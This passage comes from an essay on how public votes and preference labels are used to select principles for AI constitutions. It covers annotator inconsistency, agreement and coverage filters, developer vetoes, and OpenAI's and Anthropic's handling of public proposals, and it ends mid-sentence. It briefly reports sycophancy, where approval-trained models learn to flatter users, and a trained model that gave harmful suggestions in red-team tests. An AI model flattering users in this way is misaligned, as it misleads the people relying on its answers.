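In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of these cases, or 20 per cent. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all exactly the same, and classified 25 as non-attitudes. One participant had given the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another had given 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because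 it can seem either balanced or evasive. (The researchers chose these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so they illustrate the problem but do not reveal how common it is.)

They tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of 281 comparisons, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One participant gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another version of the same request.

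These errors appear to lean in one direction, so collecting more labels probably would not average them out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A principle about caution could therefore gain or lose agreement depending on which annotators the developer keeps.

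This does not discredit preference data in general. Most ratings of the reworded prompts were stable, and choosing between two answers is probably easier than rating one on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. HH-RLHF also leaves out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Preference data is most doubtful in value-laden and ambiguous cases, where a public principle is also most likely to differ from what a judge would do without it.

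The same doubts apply to public votes. Ghafouri and colleagues include the principles behind constitutional AI among the human judgments that may not measure anything stable, and they think that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task than answering an abstract question. Someone who votes "agree" on "The AI should be fair" may never have considered what that would mean for a chatbot. People may also mean different things by the same word, such as "helpful", which Ghafouri and colleagues note can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Asking the question twice will not reveal this problem if each person always has the same meaning in mind. A high group-aware consensus score could therefore partly reflect agreement on a word whose meaning voters don't share.

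Polis lets participants without an opinion press "pass", which is an advantage here. The 2023 votes could also be used for a rough consistency check, because participants voted on several near-duplicates, including ten statements about objectivity and bias. Each person voted on about 38 of the 275 statements. If the platform had shown statements at random, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair. That is too few to judge consistency from one pair, but ten statements make 45 pairs, which would give about 870 cases of one person voting on both statements. If many people agreed with one statement and disagreed with its near-duplicate, the consensus scores would be less trustworthy.

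Unstable votes do not rescue the agreement filter, however. When two unreliable measures disagree, the disagreement alone does not reveal which is wrong.

Labels can be stable and still differ from what people want on reflection. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people sincerely ask for an accurate and honest AI but reward answers that agree with them. Models trained on approval learn to flatter, a well-documented problem called sycophancy. Annotators who cannot evaluate a legal or medical answer may also judge it by its length, fluency and confidence. If this is right, a public principle such as "correct the user's mistakes" could have low agreement with existing labels because it better expresses what people want.

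Supporters of public constitutions can use only part of this argument. Kazeev and Phan also limit how far a constitution should follow the public's stated values. They propose a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let the public settle value trade-offs above it. A popular principle that favoured comforting falsehoods would fall below that minimum even if every annotator liked its results.

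### What label-derived principles leave out

A preference label records only a choice, not the reason for it, which is a problem for the premise that a good principle reproduces what people want. *Beyond Preferences* (Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase the concern in English, and the other asks what the two strange words mean. The annotator preferred the second because the first seemed snarky and dismissive, but someone who saw only the label might conclude that the annotator likes detail.

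To use such reasons, the researchers built a constitution of ten principles from two sources. The first was HelpSteer2, a preference dataset in which annotators explain their choices. A language model turned the explanations into general principles, a program grouped the similar ones, and the model summarised each group. The researchers kept the five summaries that, when applied, best matched the annotators' labels.

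The other five principles came from PRISM, whose participants described in their own words how an AI should behave before they talked to one. The researchers did not test these principles against labels, because the participants' statements were not about particular pairs of answers. Instead, they ranked each group of statements by how similar its members were, as a rough sign of consensus. So although their method uses an agreement filter, the researchers exempted the kind of general statement that a public process collects.

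For comparison, the researchers used Findeis and colleagues' method to derive ten principles from the HelpSteer2 labels alone. Nearly all are about giving clear, detailed and relevant explanations. The list based on reasons and values also covers avoiding false or harmful information, acting without bias, and being kind.

For their own use, 41 of the 51 people who saw both lists in full preferred the one based on reasons and values, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favored it, two favored the label-derived list, and six rated them equally. But the advantage disappeared when another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each list. Average personal agreement was 4.57 out of 5 for the label-derived principles and 4.44 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. The clearest difference was on fairness, where the label-derived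 principles scored slightly higher.

The researchers conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but part of the explanation may be simpler. Almost nobody objects to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own, so nearly every principle scores close to the maximum, which leaves little room for differences. When readers see both lists side by side, they can see that one has ten ways of asking for a good explanation and nothing about bias or falsehood. Factual accuracy was the most common reason people gave for preferring one list over the other, yet the relevant principle ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles individually. The sample was also small, with around 15 ratings per principle.

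This is a problem for any filter that scores principles one at a time, because the score does not reflect whether a principle fills a gap in the list. In HelpSteer2, only 0.7 per cent of the annotators' explanations contained words related to fairness and 2.5 per cent contained words related to safety, compared with 11.5 and 10.7 per cent of the PRISM statements. Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues point out that people seldom mention a value when reacting to particular answers if the model already respects it or if ordinary requests rarely raise it. A principle about such a value will be relevant to few labelled pairs, which lowers its score because their scoring rule divides the number of correct verdicts by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. A principle that is right on all of 12 relevant pairs therefore scores 12/21, or 57 per cent, while one that is right on 840 of 1,200 scores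 69 per cent.

The researchers also trained a Mistral-7B model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. By the researchers' own count, the model trained on label-derived principles made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of its answers, and the other model in 11 per cent. The two models did equally well on a test of general knowledge.

The experiment does not isolate the benefit of knowing people's reasons, because the preferred list also drew on a second dataset about general values, which may account for most of the result. An effect of general values would be more relevant to a public constitution, since the statements people submitted in 2023 were general statements of the same kind. The result suggests that principles can fit the labels well and still form a constitution that most people do not want. It does not show that a principle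 is good because it contradicts the labels. Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues warn that their scores are not a valid expression of public support, and that the people affected should discuss and ratify any constitution the method produces.

### What a mismatch can reveal

Suppose that agreement does carry some information, so that bad principles fail the test more often than good ones. A principle that fails may still be more likely good than bad. Imagine that the filter fails 80 per cent of bad principles and 30 per cent of good ones, and that after moderation and voting only one public principle in ten is bad. Then

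$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{fails})=\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.3}\approx 0.23$$

More than three quarters of the principles that fail would be good. If half of all public principles were bad, 73 per cent of those that fail would be bad, and the filter would look much more sensible. These numbers are invented, but anyone who concludes that a failing principle is "probably bad" has to assume something about how many bad principles get through the vote.

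An extreme score, by contrast, can expose a mistake even if the preference labels are wrong. Suppose a principle covers 500 pairs and matches the labels on only 100. A principle unrelated to the annotators' choices would match about 250, give or take 20, so the disagreement must have a systematic cause. Perhaps the judge misread a clumsy phrase such as "least unlikely to offend", or the annotators shared a bad habit, as with the invented links. Reading 30 of the mismatched pairs would usually be enough to find the cause.

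*A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the philosopher John Rawls, also offers a deeper defence of comparing principles with cases. It describes how people can test general principles of justice against their judgments about particular matters. When the two conflict, a person might amend the principle, or might decide on reflection that the judgment was a prejudice. By going back and forth, the person may reach a point where principles and judgments fit together, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. On this view, a principle that wins votes is still open to criticism. If it regularly favours answers that its own supporters find terrible, they have a reason to think again.

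Supporters of a principle that the assistant should not give medical advice might see an example in which a user asks whether two common painkillers are safe together. One answer only tells the user to see a doctor, while the other gives the standard guidance and explains when a doctor is needed. Many supporters would probably prefer the second answer and realise that they had been thinking of diagnoses rather than basic information. Others might stand by the principle because a mistake could be dangerous. Both reactions are reasonable, but someone who sees only the score has no example to react to.

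This is the best argument for using case judgments, but it does not support the filter as it stands. In reflective equilibrium, people can revise either their principles or their judgments, whereas the filter holds the labels fixed and lets only the principles change. Rawls also relied on *considered* judgments, and would set aside those that people make with hesitation, when upset, or when they stand to gain from the result. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned money per task, which Bai, Jones and colleagues say encouraged quicker conversations. A vote that takes a few seconds on Polis is hardly a considered judgment either. Most importantly, Rawls describes bringing a person's principles into line with their own judgments, not someone else's. If I support free speech and a stranger prefers the more restrictive of two answers, we disagree, but my own views may still be consistent.

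Buyl and colleagues found that free speech consistently ranked below helpfulness, and they object to this result because most countries have signed a treaty that recognises free speech as a fundamental right. They trust the principle more than the choices behind the ranking, whereas an agreement filter would do the reverse.

### Checking principles against the same public

Psychologists say a measure has criterion validity when its results agree with an accepted standard. A short questionnaire for depression has it if its results match the diagnoses that clinicians reach after long interviews. The comparison is informative because the interviews are more trustworthy than the questionnaire, and because the clinicians make their diagnoses without seeing its results.

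Prior preference data meet the second of these conditions, since the annotators never saw the public principles. But there is no good reason to trust these data more than the public about what the public wants. They may be a decent standard for testing whether a judge can recognise a clear explanation, but they are a poor standard for how an assistant should treat religion, free speech or disability, particularly if few of the pairs concern those subjects.

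A better standard would come from the people who supported the principles, judging cases to which the principles apply. The test could go like this:

1. Researchers write prompts on the principle's subject and collect two answers to each that differ in the relevant way.
2. Participants drawn at random from the public process choose the better answer, without seeing the principle.
3. A separate random group sees the principle and chooses the answer that follows it more closely.
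4. Some people in both groups judge a few of the same pairs again several weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order.
5. The AI judge applies the principle to the same pairs, and the researchers compare its verdicts with both sets of human choices.

Using separate groups matters because people who have just read a principle may feel obliged to prefer the answer that follows it. The repeated pairs are a small version of the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, and would show which pairs people have no settled view about. The two sets of choices also separate problems that a single agreement score runs together:

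| Does the judge read the principle as people do? | Do people prefer the answer that the principle favours? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The principle works as its supporters intended, even if it contradicts the prior data |
| Yes | No | People's general views conflict with their choices, and they should see the conflict |
| No | Yes | The judge misreads a principle that leads to answers people like |
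| No | No | The judge misreads the principle, and people also dislike what it really favours |

Only the second and fourth rows give any reason to doubt the principle, and even then the public may change its mind about the cases instead. Who may remove a principle after such a result is a separate question.

The researchers would also have to report results for each opinion group. Otherwise, a principle that passed the vote because both groups supported it could fail because of the larger group's choices alone.

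The testing would take considerable effort, but not an absurd amount. Suppose that 15 people judge each pair, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the answer most of the public would choose. Their majority choice will then be right about 95 per cent of the time. Testing all 75 public principles on 100 pairs each would take 112,500 choices, or about 112 for each of 1,002 participants. That is a lot to ask of people who cast about 38 quick votes each in 2023, especially since each choice would require reading two full answers. Testing only the ten principles with the most worrying scores would take 15,000 choices, or about 15 each. Using a separate group to judge which answer follows the principle would double these figures. The prior data could sensibly be used to help choose the ten.

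Parts of such a test already exist. OpenAI used new rankings from the public to correct rules it had written in its Model Spec. An agreement filter would instead use annotators' old judgments to correct rules written by the public.

OpenAI explains that after ranking the answers to a prompt, the same participants scored six general criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add and score others. This links each participant's general views to their own choices, as reflective equilibrium requires. As a test of public principles, however, the method doesn't measure wider support for the criteria that a participant added, because nobody else saw or rated them. And because the ranking came first, people may have chosen criteria that justified the ranking they had just made.

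New labels from the same public would remove the circularity, but people might still prefer responses for being flattering, confident or long. Asking them to explain their choices would catch some of these cases, since a reason such as "it sounded more professional" counts for less than one about the content. For factual matters, checking the facts is a better standard than anyone's preference. Researchers can test whether a principle against invented sources improves a judge's choices by opening the links in the responses to see whether the sources exist.

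## What a technical veto does to democratic legitimacy

Even when a public principle fails a fair test, in which its own supporters judged the cases, somebody still has to decide whether to remove it. In 2023 that decision would have fallen to Anthropic and CIP, which had already handled the moderation, the cut-off and the merging. If they had wanted only better training labels from the public, they could have used any filter that improved the labels. But a public constitution also supports the claim that people outside the company had a real say in how the model behaves, and a veto can weaken that claim even when it improves the model.

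### Where legitimacy comes from

A decision about an AI's principles is legitimate to the degree that the people who live with it have good reason to accept it, even if they would have decided differently. One such reason is a fair procedure, in which people could find out the rules beforehand, the organisers applied them evenly, and nobody with a stake in the outcome could bend them. Another is an effective say, meaning that different votes would have produced a different model. This differs from a principle's influence, which concerns labels. Good results also count, since people forgive a lot of overbearing behaviour from an institution that reliably serves them well.

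A process can be fair, adopt many public proposals or produce a good constitution without giving the public any say. A lottery among the 275 statements would have been fair, but the voters would have had no say in the result. A developer that adopts only the proposals it already favoured gives them no say either, however many it adopts. A wise committee could write an excellent constitution without consulting the public.

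McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, observe that employees of the AI companies write most of these documents, with some outside consultation but no democratic process. By that standard, a public constitution that loses 20 of its 75 principles to a filter still contains 55 more public principles than usual. This comparison is a little too kind to the developer, though, because a company that asks the public for principles and then discards some of them may be breaking a promise that a company that never asks hasn't made.

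The promise matters because participants probably have little else to rely on. McMullan and Frazier argue that the more expressive parts of an AI constitution are protected speech in the United States, so the government could not normally dictate them. A law forcing a company to publish whatever the public voted for would presumably face the same objection.

### What makes a veto technical

A principle can fail for several reasons that resemble a technical veto. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would get it reinstated.

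| How the principle is lost | Example | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Vote threshold | A statement with 84 per cent agreement in both groups, just under the 2023 cut-off | More votes |
| Safety limit announced in advance | A proposal that the model should help with mass manipulation | A change in the published limit |
| Finding that it cannot be built | "The AI should report illegal activity", for a model with no means of reporting | A new capability |
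| Technical veto | A principle on disability that applies to 1.2 per cent of the test pairs | A different judge, set of prompts or cut-off |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a commitment not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, which is a limit of the kind in the second row. Someone who dislikes such a limit can at least read it before proposing anything and argue with its content. The last row is the only one where the principle's fate depends on how the developer chose to measure it.

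The boundaries are not sharp. In 2023 the votes determined the ranking, but the researchers decided where to cut it off. And if a principle changes no labels, even on prompts written for it and with several capable judges, the developer has nearly shown that this kind of training cannot implement it. Still, anyone who knows what tools a model has can check that it cannot call the police, while checking a claim about labels takes an experiment that perhaps only the developer can run.

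It also matters whether the developer removes the principle from the random draw that supplies the judge's prompts, from the published constitution, or from both. Removing it from the draw and leaving the text unchanged is the worst option, because readers will go on believing that the principle shapes the model. Removing it from both also removes the evidence that the public asked for it. The developer could instead remove it from the draw and keep it in the text, with a note explaining why it currently plays no part in training.

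There is some precedent for such a document. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec. A published text can therefore include aims that training has not reached, as long as the developer admits this. Hitzig and colleagues released the large set of public criteria alongside the short, pruned one, so anyone can see what was pruned. They also attached a notice that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's. A developer worried about appearing to endorse a principle could attach a similar notice.

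### The case against the veto

The 2023 participants voted on how an AI should behave. Nobody asked them whether a principle should also have to change a judge's labels, or match the choices of workers on Mechanical Turk, before it counted. They did not accept such a filter by joining the process, because people can only accept rules that they could have known about. The participants did not approve the details of moderation or merging either, but unlike moderation, a filter on the finished list would overturn a result.

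The thresholds are a further problem, because they contain value judgments that look like engineering. Let $p$ be the probability that a principle which fails the test is really a bad one. Removing it is worthwhile only if

$$p\times L_{\text{keep}}>(1-p)\times L_{\text{drop}}$$

where $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the cost of keeping a bad principle and $L_{\text{drop}}$ is the cost of losing a good one. In the earlier invented example, where one public principle in ten was bad, $p$ came to 0.23. Removal then makes sense only for someone who thinks that keeping a bad principle is at least 3.4 times as costly as losing a good one. If half of the principles were bad, removal would make sense even for someone who thought that losing a good one was twice as costly. Every cut-off implies some ratio between the two costs, whether or not the person who chose it had one in mind, and nothing in the data determines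 what the ratio should be.

A coverage threshold has a more specific bias, against small groups. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of users, and one in ten of its members' prompts raises the subject of a principle written for them. If nobody else raises it, the principle applies to 0.5 per cent of prompts. That is far below any threshold researchers have used, even if the group relies on the assistant more than anyone else. Group-aware consensus is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one, but applying a coverage threshold afterwards lets the large group prevail because it writes more prompts.

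The developer runs the test and picks the judge, the prompts, the preference data and the wording of the instructions, and it may have commercial reasons to prefer some principles to others. Suppose that a good principle has a 30 per cent chance of failing under any one set-up. If the developer tries five set-ups, the chance that the principle fails at least once is $1-0.7^5$, or 83 per cent. (The real figure would be lower, since the set-ups would have much in common.) This can happen without bad faith, because a team that is uneasy about a principle will naturally try another judge when the principle passes, and will feel less need to when it fails. The principle's supporters cannot appeal to anyone outside the company, because, as McMullan and Frazier note, no independent body settles disputes about what an AI constitution means.

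*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares AI models to human judges and asks how a democracy can bind powerful interpreters to its rules in cases that the lawmakers did not foresee. An AI judge that ignores a principle, or reads it oddly, has not been bound by it, but the filter counts this failure against the principle. The more a judge's own preferences override the principles it is given, the more public principles the filter will remove.

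### Two replies

Defenders of the veto can point out that an inert principle gives its supporters no effective say, because the judge labels as it did before the principle was added. Winning the vote got them only a line in a document. If that line is removed, they lose recognition but no control over the model. Removing it may even be more respectful, since keeping it misleads readers about what shaped the model.

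This argument is a convincing reason to tell people which principles are inert, but it doesn't by itself justify removing them. The best available justification is that removal makes room for another principle. If the developer replaces an inert principle with the next statement in the voters' ranking, and that statement does change labels, the public has more say than before. The replacement has to come from the ranking rather than the developer's preferences, and it could also turn out to be inert.

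The reply does not defend the agreement filter. A principle that contradicts the prior data on many pairs and changes the judge's decisions gives its supporters a real say, which the veto takes away.

Kazeev and Phan offer a more fundamental reply. They accept the value of democratic legitimacy but argue that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. Majorities have often endorsed rules that excluded or discriminated against people. They cite UNICEF estimates suggesting that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe a child cannot be brought up properly without physical punishment. They also worry that negotiation among people with such views can give the views an approval they would not otherwise have.

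All of this seems right, and it should trouble anyone who thinks a vote settles every question about a principle, but it does not justify a technical veto. A principle that told the assistant to recommend smacking children might have very high influence, and also high agreement on data from parents who smack their children. Neither score measures what is wrong with it. Kazeev and Phan are, if anything, more critical of preference data than of public votes. They say that "aligned to aggregate preference" means in practice aligned to whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to sample.

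Kazeev and Phan's argument supports a limit on content, which is the safety limit in the second row of the table. They would publish each version of this fixed minimum with its rationale and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Above that minimum, they would leave some trade-offs open, including individualism against collectivism, which was one of the questions that split the 2023 participants. A developer could not cite them to justify settling such a question with a label score.

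### What OpenAI did with public proposals

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in stating that the public should have control. Its 2025 Model Spec says that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes collective alignment as one way to maintain that control. OpenAI's 2025 study is therefore a useful record of what happens when public proposals reach a developer that can refuse them.

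The participants came originally from more than 50 countries, and about a third lived in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI found that an AI ranker applying the Model Spec agreed with them about 80 per cent of the time, and especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

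OpenAI divided the resulting proposals into clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, and changes of principle. It said openly that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher it stood in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give matching accounts of the main decisions:

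| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions, but safeguards needed more work |

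The adopted change was a modest success. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group for manipulation. The new text allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the subject, such as a specific politician, party or campaign. OpenAI has held to its refusal, and its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution even when a person reviews each one first.

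OpenAI justified both refusals with reasons about harm and readiness that a reader can dispute, so neither was a technical veto. Someone might argue, for example, that campaigns already target voters with other tools. OpenAI also had information that the participants lacked, or at least had not been asked to consider. The participants judged single answers, so a person who approved of one tailored political message never had to think about ten million of them. This is a respectable reason to overrule a majority, and it could not have come from an influence score.

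The less visible part of the process is closer to a technical veto, because in the automated version an amendment reached the internal review only if it brought the AI ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI acknowledges that the outcome can change with the model behind the ranker, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it reads the Spec. During the review, the researchers revised the surviving proposals by hand. They did not take the final wording back to the participants, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study. OpenAI adds that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy because people find such parts hard to interpret.

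It also reports a human-led version, in which a researcher read the responses as a whole and proposed changes. A model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address the intent of each change. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. This single case suggests that people's stated reasons contain information that a score based on their choices leaves out.

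### What survived the 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the official change log, which covers context and memory, human oversight, side effects and the removal of most style guidance. None of the changes it describes reverses the 2025 wording on political content, which probably survives in some form, though a revision this large may well have moved or reworded it. The requirement to approach questions objectively, which participants had strongly supported, remains among the firmer rules. But OpenAI had written that rule itself, so its survival is not evidence that the public had any effect.

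The Model Spec update did not change the distribution of power. In Infobae's account, OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers work within those limits, and users work within the limits set by both. OpenAI again invited comments on the values and trade-offs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same.

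Mowshowitz also objected to one change that bears on vetoes. "Love humanity" and "be curious" had been whole sections of the Spec, and OpenAI cut them back under the heading of style guidance. He thinks that loving humanity is not a style. Whoever is right, the label matters because a company seems to need less justification for dropping a style rule than for dropping a value. A developer could use the label "low coverage" in the same way to reject a public principle with little explanation. The revision also shows that, unless the developer promises otherwise, a later edit can remove a publicly supported sentence even after it has been adopted.

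### The public principle in Claude

Anthropic has put at least one principle from the 2023 project into a production model. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's description of those models, reports that the company added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, and credits the Collective Constitutional AI research. This is presumably the disability principle from the public list. Anthropic does not seem to have announced adopting any of the other 74.

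The choice is awkward for supporters of a filter. If the principle's real coverage is close to the 1.2 per cent in the earlier invented example, a coverage threshold would have rejected the only public principle known to have reached millions of users. Anthropic evidently saw merit in it that did not depend on how often it applied, perhaps because its own constitution had nothing similar.

The participants still got little from this. Anthropic used its own judgment to pick one principle out of 75, without involving the voters. Outsiders also can't easily trace what happened to any one principle, now that Anthropic writes the constitution as continuous prose.

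### A promise of no filter

Governments have much more experience than AI companies of asking the public for proposals and receiving some they dislike. The best-known recent case is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a vote in parliament or a referendum, or be enacted directly by regulation.

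The convention's members produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 in June 2020 and openly rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Some of the accepted proposals were later weakened or never carried out. The members had wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law that followed set the limit at two and a half. They had proposed a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms, and the government started it at 1,800. A promised referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

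The members met again in February 2021 to judge the response. They gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring the emissions target closer.

These verdicts come from people who gave up many weekends to the work, so they may be harsher than the public's would have been. The government also had some defensible reasons, and in a democracy parliament is entitled to amend what a panel of 150 people recommends. The damage seems to have come from the gap between what Macron promised and what the government did. If he had said at the start that ministers would examine each proposal and might weaken it, the same outcome would have been disappointing but not a breach of faith. The three open refusals were easy to see and argue about. The quieter reductions, which weakened proposals while nominally accepting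 them, are more like a developer keeping a principle in the published constitution but dropping it from the judge's prompts.

### Which proposals governments carry out

One case cannot show whether authorities choose among proposals in any regular way. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith, Galais and Alarcón, 2018) follows 571 proposals from local participatory processes in Spain. Authorities were more likely to act on proposals that came from participatory budgeting or better-run processes. Their decisions also depended strongly on how much a proposal cost, how far it challenged existing policy, and how much support it had inside the local government.

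A proposal did best if it was easy to implement and the authorities already more or less agreed with it. OpenAI's decisions fit this pattern fairly well, since it adopted a clarification and declined a change of substance. The erotica proposal is a partial exception, because it matched OpenAI's earlier intentions but still had to wait because it was hard to do safely. Three decisions are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

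An influence filter does the opposite of cherry-picking, because it removes principles that change little, which an authority in the Spanish study would have found easiest to accept. An agreement filter removes principles that conflict with choices the developer has already collected and trained on, so it automates the cherry-picking of proposals that challenge nothing. A developer who applied both would keep only principles that change the model in directions the old data already favour. The scores would make this narrow selection look like quality control.

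The comparison is limited because a town council saves money by not building a swimming pool, while a developer saves almost nothing by leaving out a principle, at least when the judge reads one randomly drawn principle at a time. In that case, developers have less excuse than councils for rejecting proposals because of expense.

### Conditions for a tolerable veto

A veto does the least harm if the developer announces it before inviting anyone to take part. The developer should name the judge, the source of the prompts, any preference data and the cut-offs, and say how much it minds losing a good principle compared with keeping a bad one. Fixing these choices in advance stops the developer from trying one set-up after another until a principle fails. Announcing them also lets people decide whether to take part on those terms. If the developer later replaces the judge, it should rescore every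 principle, including the ones that failed.

Afterwards, the developer should publish the scores of all the principles. If it published only the failures, nobody could tell whether a favoured principle with an equally bad score had been kept. A proposer who is told only that coverage was 1.2 per cent can't tell whether the wording or the prompts were at fault, so the developer should add the results on prompts written for the subject and a few pairs that the judge got wrong. McMullan and Frazier think that the US government could probably require companies to publish their constitutions and to disclose whether these contain certain provisions. Disclosure may therefore be one of the few protections that a law could give participants.

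Supporters of a failing principle then need a chance to answer. They might show that the judge misread it, supply prompts that the test left out, or concede the point. Polis does not require people to defend their statements, and many proposers would not want to, so a small random panel of people who voted for the principle could reply for them. The researchers should have to respond in writing before the principle is removed from the draw.

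Participants should make the final decision. This seems feasible, since Hitzig and colleagues had 685 of the roughly 1,000 people in the original study return for a second one. If a developer flagged ten principles and 685 people returned to consider three each, every principle would get about 205 votes, enough for a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Participants would read each principle, its scores, the reply and some example pairs, then vote to keep or drop it. It seems reasonable to require the same breadth of support for dropping a principle as for including it, so that it stays unless both opinion groups want it removed. People who return may be more engaged, so the organisers could compare them with a fresh sample, as Hitzig and colleagues did with 297 newcomers.

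A developer with no time for a second vote could suspend the principle instead of removing it. The developer would take it out of the random draw, keep it in the published text with its score and a note, and put it to the participants of the next public process. Only dangerous principles cannot wait for that process, and for those the developer should rely on a safety limit it announced at the start.

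## Rewriting weak principles instead of dropping them

Suspending a principle without changing its wording helps if the test was at fault, but "Choose the response that is most acceptable" will be just as vague at the next public process. A developer can instead make the wording more precise, and two published methods do this automatically. They have different targets, and only one uses the old labels.

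### Rewriting to fit the old labels

Clifford and colleagues call their method ICAI+, because it adds early filtering and a rewriting step to Inverse Constitutional AI. It works like this:

1. A program sets aside 100 labelled response pairs, and a language model proposes candidate principles that might explain the labels in the dataset.
2. A judge applies each candidate to the 100 pairs, one pair at a time.
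3. After 20 or 50 pairs, depending on the model and dataset, the program discards any candidate with coverage below 2 or 4 per cent. Once a candidate has more than four verdicts, the program also discards it if its agreement is below a floor, usually 55 per cent.
4. If agreement falls in a middle band, usually 55 to 65 per cent, the program collects a few pairs on which the candidate failed and a few on which it succeeded. The language model uses them to rewrite it.
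5. The new version joins the other candidates and faces the same tests. The program stops when it has 50 principles.

The rewriting prompt tells the model that the principle "frequently disagrees with ground truth annotations". It instructs the model to correct the principle's failures and keep its successes by adding conditions, exceptions or more precise language. One of the resulting principles favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

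The gains from rewriting are modest. A majority vote of the principles on a list matched 64.6 per cent of new labels, up from 60.7 per cent with ordinary Inverse Constitutional AI. A judge that read the whole list gained only about one percentage point. The judge and the majority vote also agreed on 78.4 per cent of pairs, up from 73.4 per cent.

To separate the effect of rewriting from that of filtering, Clifford and colleagues compared 12 rewritten principles with 12 that had never needed rewriting. All 24 had passed the filter. Majority votes among the rewritten principles matched significantly more labels. The two sets contained different principles, so the comparison does not measure how much rewriting improved any one of them. Models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied (80.9 per cent, down from 82.8). Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model,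 which may have handled the added exceptions poorly.

The program discards principles too early. A principle with a true agreement rate of 70 per cent has a 16 per cent chance of matching two or fewer of its first five labels, and the program would then discard it. This loss is acceptable when a model can write a replacement in seconds, but not when the principle has passed a public vote.

The bigger problem is that ICAI+ treats the annotators' labels as "ground truth". If a developer used it on public principles, the old annotators would again overrule the public, as they do with an agreement filter. Suppose the principle against citing sources that do not exist has 60 per cent agreement. Its failures would include pairs in which annotators preferred an answer with a dead link. A model that must treat those labels as correct has to find an exception that excuses the link, perhaps "unless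 the sources make the response more informative". The new version would score better but defeat the purpose of the principle. In one way this is worse than dropping the principle, because the published list would still credit it to the public even though its exceptions came from the annotators.

The procedure would work with any labels. Most of the circularity would disappear if the principle's own supporters judged which prompts on its subject were failures and which were successes.

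### Rewriting to reduce disagreement

The other method, from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), needs no preference labels. It treats a principle like a statute, and counts the principle as ambiguous if reasonable interpreters apply it differently to the same case. A judge model simulates these interpreters using 12 reading strategies adapted from a legal manual by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One strategy is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, another is to consider the purpose behind them, and a third is to treat any list in the rule as complete.

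Under each strategy, the judge decides whether a response complies with the rule. If a share $p$ of the 12 verdicts is "yes", the disagreement on case $s$ is the entropy

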